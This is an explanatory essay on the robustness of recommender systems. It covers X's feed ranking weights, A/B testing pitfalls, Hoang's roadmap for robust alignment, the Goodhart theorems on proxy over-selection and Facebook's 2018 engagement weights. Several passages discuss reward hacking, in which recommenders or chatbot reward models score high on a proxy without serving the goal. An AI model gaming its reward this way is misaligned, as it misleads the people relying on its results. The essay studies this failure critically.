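# Robustness of recommender systems to misspecified objectives, biased data and distribution shift

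## How recommenders choose, and what robust alignment asks of them

A recommender system is an algorithm that selects and orders items for each user from a large collection. Social networks use recommenders to fill their feeds, video services to pick the next clip, and shops to suggest products. Nobody could look through the whole collection, so the order largely determines what a person sees.

Companies train recommenders mostly on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Engagement is a measurable proxy that the system optimises in place of its goal, which is usually some notion of value to users and society that nobody can measure directly. Higher engagement often does reflect greater value, but people also watch videos they later regret and reply to posts out of anger, and those actions count as successes too.

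Recommenders have other problems besides an imperfect proxy. Users can react only to what the system showed them, which distorts the data. Some accounts are fake, users' habits change, sometimes within days, and ranking code contains errors. Robustness researchers study how a recommender behaves under these conditions. Some think this matters more than how well the system would serve people if everything worked as designed.

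### One feed request

In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its For You feed. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the release was much fuller than earlier ones and included the ranking weights in use. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, follows a single request from start to finish. Papers from LinkedIn and Instagram describe the same basic sequence, so X can serve as the example.

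The system first selects candidates with a fast method, because running a large model over every post on the platform would take too long. *Recommended Selves* (2026) reports that this step typically reduces potentially millions of items to about 500; X gathers a few thousand. Some of these are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from a retrieval model that represents the user and each post as lists of numbers and picks posts whose lists are close to the user's. Later stages can remove irrelevant posts but cannot recover relevant ones missed here. Candidate selection therefore favours recall over precision, which *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains as accepting some irrelevant items to avoid losing relevant ones.

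Next, a model predicts what the user would do with each candidate. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, including the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads up to 1,000 posts from a member's recent history, together with the member's action on each. Such systems depend heavily on logged behavior. Twitter's engineers still defined hundreds of features by hand in 2023, such as an author's follower count, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X's current model instead learns what is relevant from the user's past interactions.

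The predictions then go into the ranking score, the number by which the system orders the posts:

score = Σₖ wₖ · P(action k)

Here P(action k) is the predicted probability that this user will take action k on this post, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that action. X gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply, 0.2% of a copied link and 0.01% of a report. The positive terms add up to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.14, the report term subtracts about 0.023, and the score is about 0.117.

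The formula weights the predicted probabilities of actions and does not count past actions, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score, but these weights also make it sensitive to small errors in the predicted probabilities. If the true chance of a report in the example were 0.05% rather than 0.01%, the correct score would be about 0.023, a fifth of what the system computed.

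The model learns the probabilities, but someone has to choose the weights. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Instagram uses an automated search to tune them on live traffic against a few headline metrics. The score is therefore a proxy for metrics such as the number of visits, which are themselves a proxy for value. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's piece on the 2023 release, notes that platforms adjust the weights frequently.

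Re-ranking rules apply after the sum. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so one prolific account cannot fill the feed. The system can lift one little-seen post by a small author towards slot 15 or 16, and another step spreads out similar posts. X then selects 50 posts, applies visibility filters that can drop some of them, and shows 35. The filters are stricter for posts from accounts the user does not follow. A platform may also lower the score of an item it judges harmful or of poor quality, which engineers call demotion.

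Finally, the system logs what the user did and trains on the log. LinkedIn treats each post it has shown as one training example, labels it with the member's actions, and keeps a random tenth of the posts that drew no click. It updates its models daily. This creates a feedback loop, because today's ranking determines which posts can collect reactions, and those reactions shape tomorrow's ranking. If nobody sees a post, the log contains no evidence that anyone would have valued it. Hertel and colleagues note that very active members dominate each day's data, though they have seen no sign so far that this makes the model worse for less frequent visitors.

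### Offline tests and A/B tests

One of the two ways engineers judge a change to such a system is an offline test, in which they hold back part of the log and check how well the new model predicts it. LinkedIn's team measures this with AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen post the member acted on above a randomly chosen post the member did not act on. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

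Offline tests are quick and expose nobody to a bad feed, but they can mislead. Hertel and colleagues describe how a member who lingers on one post is more likely to linger on others in the same visit. During training, their model could use what had happened on those neighbouring posts, but that information does not exist yet in live use. The team fixed the problem by shuffling the order of posts within each visit. A deeper limitation is that the log records only behaviour. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), standard accuracy measures treat that behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. A model can therefore get full marks for predicting clicks that people regret.

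In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns live users to the new or old version of a system, then compares the groups. When LinkedIn tested its new ranking model this way, time spent rose by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the model with these increases, but they don't measure whether members were better off for the extra time.

A/B results can also go out of date. Chen and colleagues ran six experiments on additions to Instagram's ranking score, giving each version 3% of traffic and comparing results over one week. The experiments produced 270 comparisons, of which about fourteen would have looked significant by chance alone, so the team chose in advance which metrics would count for each addition. One addition had gone live after raising sessions by 0.066%, a gain that the team had replicated. Eight weeks later the gain in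 sessions had vanished, although the addition still increased time spent in the feed. The original test was sound, but the surrounding weights were continually retuned afterwards, and Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to this retuning.

Instagram's choice of metric takes some account of robustness. The team relies on sessions because each one is a separate decision to come back, so reordering posts is less likely to inflate sessions than time spent or impressions. Sessions can still mislead, because people also return to habits they would like to drop.

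### Nominal and robust alignment

A recommender is nominally aligned if its objective agrees with the goal when the data, models and environment are as the designer assumed. It is robustly aligned if its behaviour stays acceptable even when the objective, data, models or environment are wrong in foreseeable ways. For example, a feed that ranks posts by how satisfied users say they are in a survey may be nominally aligned. Whether it is robustly aligned depends on how it behaves when the people who answer surveys differ from those who do not, when a group floods the survey with false answers, or when the satisfaction model is a year out of date.

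Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician then at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, set out the programme of aiming for the second property in *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*, published in 2018 and revised in 2020. Between the two versions, Hoang and the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote a book arguing for "robustly beneficial" AI. EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* reports that their main example was YouTube, where recommendations led to some 70% of viewing, and that they see the urgent risks in algorithms people already use.

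The roadmap lists bugs, flawed models of the world, reward hacking, biased data, side effects, distribution shift, attacks, and moral uncertainty as possible failures. Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward in a way that does not serve the goal behind it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Moral uncertainty means that people disagree, and are often unsure, about what a good outcome would be. Hoang's case for taking even small flaws seriously is partly mathematical. Maximising a measure can work against the goal when the gap between the two can take extreme values.

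Hoang divides the task among five roles and gives each a name.

1. Erin collects data.
2. Dave uses the data to infer the likely state of the world.
3. Charlie judges how desirable that state is.
4. Bob turns Charlie's judgements into rewards.
5. Alice acts, and learns to act so as to earn as much reward as possible.

Charlie's task requires deciding whose preferences count, and which ones. A person may prefer a cat video while wishing to prefer a mathematics video. Hoang calls this wish a volition and wants Charlie to estimate what people would want with better information and more thought, then combine those estimates across people. Asking everyone to vote on every option is impractical because a moderation algorithm with d settings has on the order of 2ᵈ versions. One alternative, virtual democracy, is to learn a model of each person's preferences from a limited number of comparisons and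 have the models vote.

Hoang thinks it is probably a bad idea for Bob to simply give Alice Charlie's scores as rewards, because Alice maximises reward and could do so by corrupting the data or computations that produce it. Bob should therefore also reward reliable data and penalise uncertainty in Dave's estimates, while taking into account the resources that extra reliability requires. Hoang also proposes running many copies of each role, so that a crashed or hijacked copy cannot decide the outcome.

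The weakest component limits the whole system, so perfecting one component while neglecting the others is a poor use of effort. A careful account of human values does little good if the data come from fake accounts, and clean data do not help if the system is rewarded for the wrong thing. Hoang requires only that the values from Charlie be "good enough" to avoid catastrophes, which is a more realistic target than perfection when people cannot agree on the best feed but can agree on some very bad ones.

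The roadmap is a research plan, and Hoang presents several of its parts as open problems, including how Bob could assess how well the other components are performing. It also separates the components more clearly than real platforms do. X's pipeline has a recognisable Erin (the log), Dave (the predictions) and Alice (the selection of posts), but a single list of weights fills the roles of both Charlie and Bob, so it has to both express what is desirable and steer the system. When such a list produces a bad feed, it is hard to tell whether the platform's goal was wrong or the weights rewarded it badly.

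The failures the roadmap describes enter the pipeline at different points. The table also covers misspecified objectives, which omit something that matters to the goal or give it the wrong weight, because moral uncertainty usually takes this form in practice.

| Failure | Where it enters | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Moral uncertainty and misspecified objectives | Choice of weights and headline metrics | Facebook's engagement score from 2018; Twitter's ranking against users' stated preferences |
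| Reward hacking | Training against the score or against a model of it | Kuaishou; recommenders built on language models |
| Side effects | After display, in users and creators | Simulated users whose tastes change; the feed experiment on X; TikTok under the EU Digital Services Act |
| Biased data | Logging, because only displayed items draw reactions | Tests against randomly shown items |
| Flawed world models and distribution shift | Prediction, when behaviour differs from what the model learned | Facebook and ByteDance; the pandemic |
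| Bugs | Any stage, including demotion | Facebook's ranking failure of 2021 and 2022 |
| Attacks | Logging, through false feedback | Coordinated fake ratings; the voting rules of the video-rating platform Tournesol |

### The narrower meaning of "robust recommender"

In computer science the phrase "robust recommender system" usually means something more limited. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, surveyed that literature and define robustness as the ability to give stable recommendations when part of the data is damaged. In their formal version one trains a model twice, once on clean data D and once on data with some disturbance Δ added, and measures how well each predicts the same test set. The system is robust if

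|performance(D) − performance(D + Δ)| ≤ ε for every Δ of size at most δ

where δ is the amount of damage one wants to withstand and ε the loss of performance one is willing to accept.

Some of the damage is malicious, as when an attacker creates fake users who all praise one product or tampers with an item's description. The rest is natural noise, such as an accidental click or a gift bought for someone with different tastes. Researchers respond by detecting and removing fraudsters, training models on deliberately disturbed data, or correcting interactions that look like mistakes. Zhang and colleagues leave out work that deals only with bias or sparse data because they consider these separate problems.

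This definition covers the attacks on Hoang's list and some of the problems with data, but not problems with the objective. Suppose real users reply to posts that make them angry, so a feed promotes those posts. The data are clean, the predictions hold up well against fake accounts, and the system easily meets the definition. Better defences would only make it pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

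The two meanings have a common root. In its older statistical use, according to the survey, robustness included a requirement that performance should not collapse even when the assumptions are badly wrong. Hoang's wish to avoid catastrophes is close to that, but concerns harm to people rather than prediction error. The communities have also started to mix. In *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called for a move from optimising engagement to designing systems that benefit people, and invited AI safety researchers to take part in the workshop, which the survey's first author co-organised.

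### Can anyone measure alignment?

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon wrote that a recommender is better aligned if it does more of what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate, needs less supervision from them, and carries less risk of severe unwanted effects. They then asked why recommenders are not already aligned, and an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender replied that the question made no sense without a way to measure alignment. The engineer argued that the system was already aligned in a basic sense, because people would surely prefer its suggestions to random ones, and that nobody could tell whether a change was progress without measuring alignment.

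The engineer had practical reasons to doubt that Netflix could just ask users what they want. Few users rate anything, and people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If following these stated preferences led more users to cancel, it would be unclear what they truly prefer. Netflix also earns its money from subscriptions rather than viewing hours, so its interests should roughly match what people are willing to pay for.

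This is a good objection, especially to the definition it was aimed at, because no log records what a person would have wanted after long reflection. Vendrov and Nixon later added a note conceding that the evidence linking recommenders to concrete harms was weak and speculative. But the comparison with random suggestions sets a very low bar. Another participant in the discussion proposed a somewhat higher one, that users should be better off because the recommender exists. The same participant mentioned trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended. A platform could test whether it meets that standard by turning recommendations off for a random group of users, then later asking both them and the users who kept recommendations how they were doing.

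Researchers have since measured part of the gap directly. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users on a standard psychological scale of 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers used the same scale to score the posts in each user's For You feed and in their Following feed, which holds posts from accounts the user chose. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. A second study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), gave people controls for weighting such values. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, users built feeds that reflected the values they chose and differed substantially from the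 engagement-driven ones.

So one can compare two rankings by a standard other than engagement, which partly answers the engineer. But a match with stated values is still a proxy. Someone may have good reasons to read posts they disagree with, and Epstein warns that re-ranking by personal values could produce feeds that echo the user's tastes.

Robust alignment also requires less measurement than the objection implies. An engineer can check whether demotions take effect, how far predictions drift when habits change, or how many fake accounts it takes to move a ranking, all without a complete theory of what is good for people. Long-term benefit is much harder to measure. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), which draws lessons for chatbots from recommenders, still describes measuring and optimising for long-term well-being as an open challenge. Any platform that found a promising measure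 would start to optimise it, and the measure would have to remain a good one when optimised.

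## Why a good proxy is not enough: the Goodhart theorems and a simulated recommender

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. A recommender may pick bad posts even when its proxy agrees well with the goal across all posts, because a feed shows only the posts that score highest on the proxy.

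In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out mathematically when a good proxy is not enough. Hoang had already used an early version of the result in the 2020 roadmap. The two write that the paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it mentioned YouTube.

### From correlation to selection

Take a large set of candidates, such as posts competing for a place in a feed. Each has a true value G, the goal, and a score M, the proxy. The discrepancy ξ is the difference between them:

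M = G + ξ

A post that draws angry replies may have a large positive ξ. The candidates can also be whole algorithms, for example when a platform tests several versions of its ranking and keeps the one with the best results.

Suppose that ξ is independent of G, so that knowing how good a post is reveals nothing about the error in its score. The covariance of M and G is then Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(ξ). If ε² stands for Var(ξ)/Var(G), the correlation between proxy and goal is

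ρ = Var(G) / √(Var(G) · Var(M)) = 1/√(1 + ε²), and therefore ε = √(1/ρ² − 1)

So ε is the typical size of the error relative to the spread of the goal. A correlation of 0.99 gives an ε of about 0.14, and a correlation of 0.9 gives about 0.48.

In this model, optimising means keeping only the top fraction α of candidates by M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between M and G among the remaining candidates. They call the Goodhart effect weak if this correlation falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further selection makes things worse.

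### Why extreme errors matter

Suppose a feed keeps only posts with M above a high threshold m. A post of value g gets in if its discrepancy exceeds m − g, so worse posts need larger discrepancies. The outcome depends on how far above the threshold the good and bad posts score.

When discrepancies follow a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that a post that needs one to pass the threshold usually only just passes. Better posts pass by a wider margin, so M remains informative. The correlation does approach zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection is safe down to a fraction of roughly α = exp(−1/(2ε²)). For a correlation of 0.99, that is about 2 posts in 100 billion, which is far stricter than any feed.

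If the errors are exponentially distributed, the expected margin is the same however large an error the post needed to get in. Bad posts that get in therefore score as well on average as good ones, so the correlation between score and value is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold. The average value of the selected posts stops rising but does not fall.

A power law has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Its density falls in proportion to x^(−β), and an error known to exceed x is on average (β − 1)/(β − 2) times x. The larger the error a post needed, the further past the threshold it tends to land. For high thresholds, the expected score of a selected post of value g is

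E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

Among the posts that pass the threshold, the average score falls as a post's worth, g, rises. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 2, selected posts worth 0.9 score 2.73 on average, while those worth 0.1 score 3.27. Worth and score are therefore negatively correlated among the selected posts, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation can reach about −0.5.

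For a power-law discrepancy and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Goodhart theorems suggest selecting a share no smaller than about ε. That limit is the top 14% when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99, and the top 48% when it is 0.9. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These percentages are only orders of magnitude. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set the variance of the evenly spread goal to 1, but it is 1/12. With the correct variance, their formulas give these averages for a correlation of 0.99:

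| Share of posts kept | Average goal, exponential discrepancy | Average goal, power-law discrepancy (β = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 14% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Top 3.5% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Top 0.005% | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The 14% rule is therefore somewhat too conservative here, since the average keeps improving until about the top 3.5%. Selecting a smaller fraction than that leads to large losses. A feed that used a single score of this kind to choose 50 posts from a million would be in the last row.

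The tail of the goal matters as well. If both the goal and the discrepancy follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top candidates approaches 1, because an extreme score usually belongs to an extremely good post. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, though this can require very strict selection. In one example with a very accurate proxy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw the strong effect only beyond about the top one in four million candidates.

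### How much harm over-selection can do

In the table's last column, the average goal is falling back towards 0.50, the value for posts chosen at random. It will not go lower, because under extreme selection ξ alone determines which posts are selected, and an independent ξ carries no information about G. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved the same for a wide class of heavy-tailed errors, provided the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter.

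With an independent discrepancy and a bounded goal, over-selection leaves the feed only as good as random suggestions, but does no further damage. Random suggestions are a low standard, since a random item from a large platform may well be spam, but the Netflix engineer used that standard to argue that recommenders are already aligned.

The same theorem helps with a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve. They gave the discrepancy a log-normal distribution, whose tail is heavy but lighter than a power law's. In their computations, the average goal rose, fell, and then rose above its first peak, but they were unsure whether to trust these results. Log-normal errors meet the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

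Unlimited harm requires the discrepancy to depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the goal can be arbitrarily bad and the discrepancy follows a power law whose tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. The discrepancy has the same variance and a mean of zero at every level of the goal, so checking either would not reveal the problem. Yet as selection becomes stricter, the average goal among the selected candidates falls without limit, because the worst candidates are the most likely to have an enormous discrepancy in their favour. For a feed, this would mean that the most harmful posts are also the most likely to get engagement vastly out of proportion to their value.

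Selecting on a proxy can fail even without heavy tails if the error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which goal values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with goal values between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored accurately. The errors average zero at every goal value, but a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a lucky error than from an excellent candidate. As selection becomes more extreme, the average goal value of those selected falls back toward 0.

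Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and classify the outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation disappears among top candidates, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
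- Strong: the goal approaches its minimum.

"Strong" therefore means a worse outcome here than in the 2024 paper. The effect in the table's power-law column is strong by the older definition because the correlation turns negative. It is only weak by the newer definition because the goal returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the Goodhart effect is benign when the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, whether their correlation is positive or negative. If the goal has variance a, the discrepancy has variance b and their covariance is c, then the average goal when the proxy exceeds a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which keeps growing with m.

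Their heavy-tailed example has a much worse result. The goal follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and large discrepancies occur mostly when the goal is small, so selecting on the proxy drives the average goal to 0. Surprisingly, for a given threshold the goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. This is partly because selection is measured by threshold, and a high threshold admits a smaller share of candidates when the tail is light. In the limit, the average goal in this example shrinks in proportion to the share selected, whatever the tail.

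### A recommender that misjudges its user

Recommenders can create such dependence themselves by changing the people who use them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a small simulation in which each item is a single number x. One can think of it as how sensational a video is. The user has an intrinsic preference θ of 0.2, but what the user has already watched pulls the current preference away from it. After t items the current preference is

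θₜ = (aθ + x₁ + … + xₜ) / (a + t)

The intrinsic preference has the same weight as *a* past items, so a user with a small *a* is more easily influenced. After 100 items, the intrinsic preference still has a third of the weight if *a* is 50, but less than 5% if *a* is 5.

The simulation repeats three steps:

1. The recommender shows an item, starting from x = 0.
2. The user asks for a higher or lower number, depending on the current preference.
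3. The recommender moves in that direction by ω/t, so its steps get smaller over time.

The candidate recommenders differ only in the step size ω. Each one's score over 100 items is Σ 1/(δ + (θₜ − xₜ)²), where δ is 0.00001. The score is high when items closely match the current preference.

The designer knows the intrinsic preference exactly but misjudges how easily the user is influenced. The proxy is the score computed with a = 50, and the goal is the score computed with the true value, a = 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes from a wide distribution and calculated both scores for each.

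The correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The recommender that did best on the goal had a step size of 0.31 and scored 56,539. The one that did best on the proxy had a step size of 0.19 and scored 61,099 on the proxy, but only 986 on the goal, less than 2% of what was attainable. By the rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.8 gives an ε of 0.75, so keeping less than the top 75% would be risky, and here only the single best of 100,000 was kept.

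The exact totals deserve little weight because a single perfect match scores 100,000, so a few near-perfect matches can determine the result. With so many step sizes, some should come very close to a perfect match, yet the best reported goal score is well below 100,000. The code probably differed in some detail from the published formulas. The goal is also questionable, because it rewards matching the user's current preference even after the recommender has shifted that preference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive but not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

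The simulation shows why offline tests can miss this kind of failure, because the log dates from before the new recommender could change anyone's behaviour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that such feedback loops could also produce heavy-tailed discrepancies, but they describe this part of their argument as speculative. A later section takes up the empirical question of how much real feeds change their users.

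### Tails on real platforms

The theorems' practical relevance depends on the distribution of the discrepancy, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on its tails. To measure the discrepancy directly, a platform would have to know the true value of many items, including the rare ones with extreme scores. The available measurements cover related quantities instead.

The true effects of product changes at Microsoft's search engine Bing have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) models these effects with a Student t distribution with about 1.3 degrees of freedom, and cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. The random error in a large A/B test, by contrast, is close to normal. Even in a typical Bing experiment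 with 20 million users, this error is about seven times the scale of the true effects, so modest measured gains are mostly luck. Outliers are mostly real, because near-normal error rarely produces such extreme values.

At Bing, the true effects have the heavy tail and the error does not, whereas Goodhart effects are strong when the error has the heavy tail. But the error here is only sampling error. The "true" effect is an effect on a metric such as click-through rate or revenue, and the gap between that metric and users' welfare may have a different tail.

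*The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company behind Snapchat, examines how engagement varies across new posts on a large short-video platform. View counts followed a power law, with the share of posts above x views falling roughly as x^(−1.5). A discrepancy with such a tail would have infinite variance, so the correlation that the Goodhart theorems start from would not exist. View time, favourites and shares looked closer to log-normal, and completion rates cannot exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues caution that power laws and log-normal distributions are hard to tell apart. Their data also average over viewers and include only posts that the ranking system showed.

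Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. But the researchers could not search every possible answer, and they think errors in practice probably depend on an answer's true quality.

All of these are tails of proxies or of sampling error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that choosing a metric with a natural upper limit, such as completion rate, may not avoid the problem, because the limit does not apply to the harm an item can do. Since ξ = M − G, an item that does enormous harm has an enormous discrepancy even if its score is ordinary.

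### The case for robustness and its price

The theorems suggest that a platform whose ranking score correlates well with what users value has learned something about typical items but little about the extreme ones that its feed will favour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that correlation alone is not a strong argument that maximising a measure is safe, especially where there are feedback loops.

Hoang also argues in the roadmap that an algorithm making billions of decisions a day will still make thousands of mistakes daily if it is right 99.9999% of the time, and that some of those mistakes may be very large. A better optimiser does not solve this, because it finds the candidates with the highest M more reliably, whatever their G. Hoang therefore wants the reward to be improved continually as people discover its flaws.

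A platform could also optimise less strictly, for example by choosing at random among the top-scoring 14% of posts, or it could combine several measures. If four measures each have a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, and their errors are independent and equally large, averaging them halves ε and raises the correlation to about 0.97. The average still has a tail as heavy as the heaviest of the four, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang recommend methods from robust statistics that limit the influence of extreme values, such as the median. But the errors in engagement signals are rarely independent, since a post that provokes outrage can get more replies, shares and watch time.

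Developers who train chatbots with a reward model often penalise the chatbot for departing from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that this safeguard can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, because a system can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely changing its behaviour and gaining no true value. Capping the reward prevents this, but a cap can also hide important differences between outcomes. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for instance, would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

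The main objection to robustness is that it reduces performance. Suppose the proxy's errors and the goal are both normally distributed, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. The top 14% of candidates are then on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a random candidate, and the top 0.1% are 3.3 standard deviations better. A cautious platform that stopped at the top 14% would give up about half of the benefit, even though normal errors made the caution unnecessary. The right amount of caution therefore depends on the tail of the error distribution, which platforms have not measured.

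The choice of performance measure also matters, because less selective ranking will almost always look worse on the metric that the platform was maximising. In the study by Shen and colleagues, shrinking the pool from 70% to 10% of creators left the recommender with fewer posts to choose from, and view time on new content fell by 12%. That is a real loss of engagement, but we cannot tell from it whether viewers lost anything they valued.

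A case from Amazon shows how different the answer can be under two measures. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, explains that product teams there received credit for the raw results of their A/B tests, so a team could benefit from running many imprecise tests and getting lucky. In 2024 one part of Amazon switched to a more cautious estimate:

credited effect = μ + σ²/(σ² + τ²) · (measured effect − μ)

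Here μ is the average true effect, σ² the variance of true effects and τ² the variance of the test's random error. If the two variances are equal, a team gets credit for only half the amount by which its result beats the average. After the change, teams launched fewer than half as many features, but Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the new formula may not explain the whole increase. A part of the company that kept using raw results saw no similar improvement.

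Platforms will still judge most safeguards by their effect on engagement and revenue, which limits what they will adopt. Hoang accepts this and argues that a safety measure is useful only if the most powerful algorithms use it, so it cannot reduce their performance too much. This constraint is practical, but it gives companies a say in which harms are worth preventing. Some safeguards may do users more good than harm even if no company would adopt them voluntarily.

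A more basic objection, which also applied to the narrower definition of a robust recommender, is that reliability does not help if the objective is wrong. Amazon's formula improves estimates of a product's effect on a chosen metric, but it would do so equally well if that metric were bad for customers. Averaging several engagement signals can likewise measure engagement very reliably, but this is little use if engagement leaves out something important, as critics said Facebook's weighted engagement score from 2018 did.

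This is a decisive objection to robust optimisation of a fixed objective. It is weaker against robust alignment, which requires a system to withstand a mistaken objective, among other failures. But that requirement makes robust alignment harder to achieve, because engineers cannot test for it using the objective alone. They need an independent way to recognise an unacceptable feed, such as surveys, outside audits or evidence of specific harms, and each of these has errors. The theorems are most worrying if those errors are largest for the most harmful content, but nobody has yet shown whether they are.

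## Facebook's weighted engagement score from 2018

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open the site, by how much "meaningful social interaction" (MSI) each post was likely to produce. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour friends, family and posts that start conversations, and that publishers and businesses would lose space. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos did people less good than interacting with others, so Zuckerberg expected users to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

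*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the company also had a business reason for the change. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and employees feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook did not publish the new weights. They became public in 2021 after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked more than 1,300 internal documents. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, recounts the history of these documents. The leak is the source for the weights, the internal research and the test results from this period. Most are known only through journalists' summaries, which rarely give sample sizes or effect sizes.

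### Choosing the weights

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both people's stated preferences and the predicted effect of feedback on posting.

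| Action | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A significant comment had at least five different words or word fragments. Hagey and Horwitz report different values for invitations, with 5 points for a reply and 30 for an RSVP, but their other figures match these. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

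The weights fit the survey poorly. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Yet a significant comment counted 30 times as much as a like, while an interaction's weight was reduced only about threefold if it came from a stranger. A reshare without added text counted as much as five likes.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the new metric was not a "sea change", because the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account. The company had also tested the scale at various strengths on some users before launch.

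### How a divisive post overtakes a popular one

The points defined the metric that Facebook wanted to raise. To see their effect on a feed, one can use them as the weights in a ranking score. Suppose a friend shares some holiday photographs and another friend shares an attack on a politician, with these invented probabilities:

| | Holiday photographs | Political attack |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 6% |
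| Emoji reaction | 1% | 1.5% |
| Reshare without text | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Significant comment | 0.2% | 1% |
| **Score if a comment is worth 5 points** | **0.28** | **0.225** |
| **Score if a comment is worth 30 points** | **0.33** | **0.475** |

Facebook's earlier weights for comments and reshares are not public, so the old score uses an assumed 5 points for each. The choice matters little, because the political post outscores the photographs only once a comment is worth about 12 likes. The photographs are still more than three times as likely as the political post to get a like.

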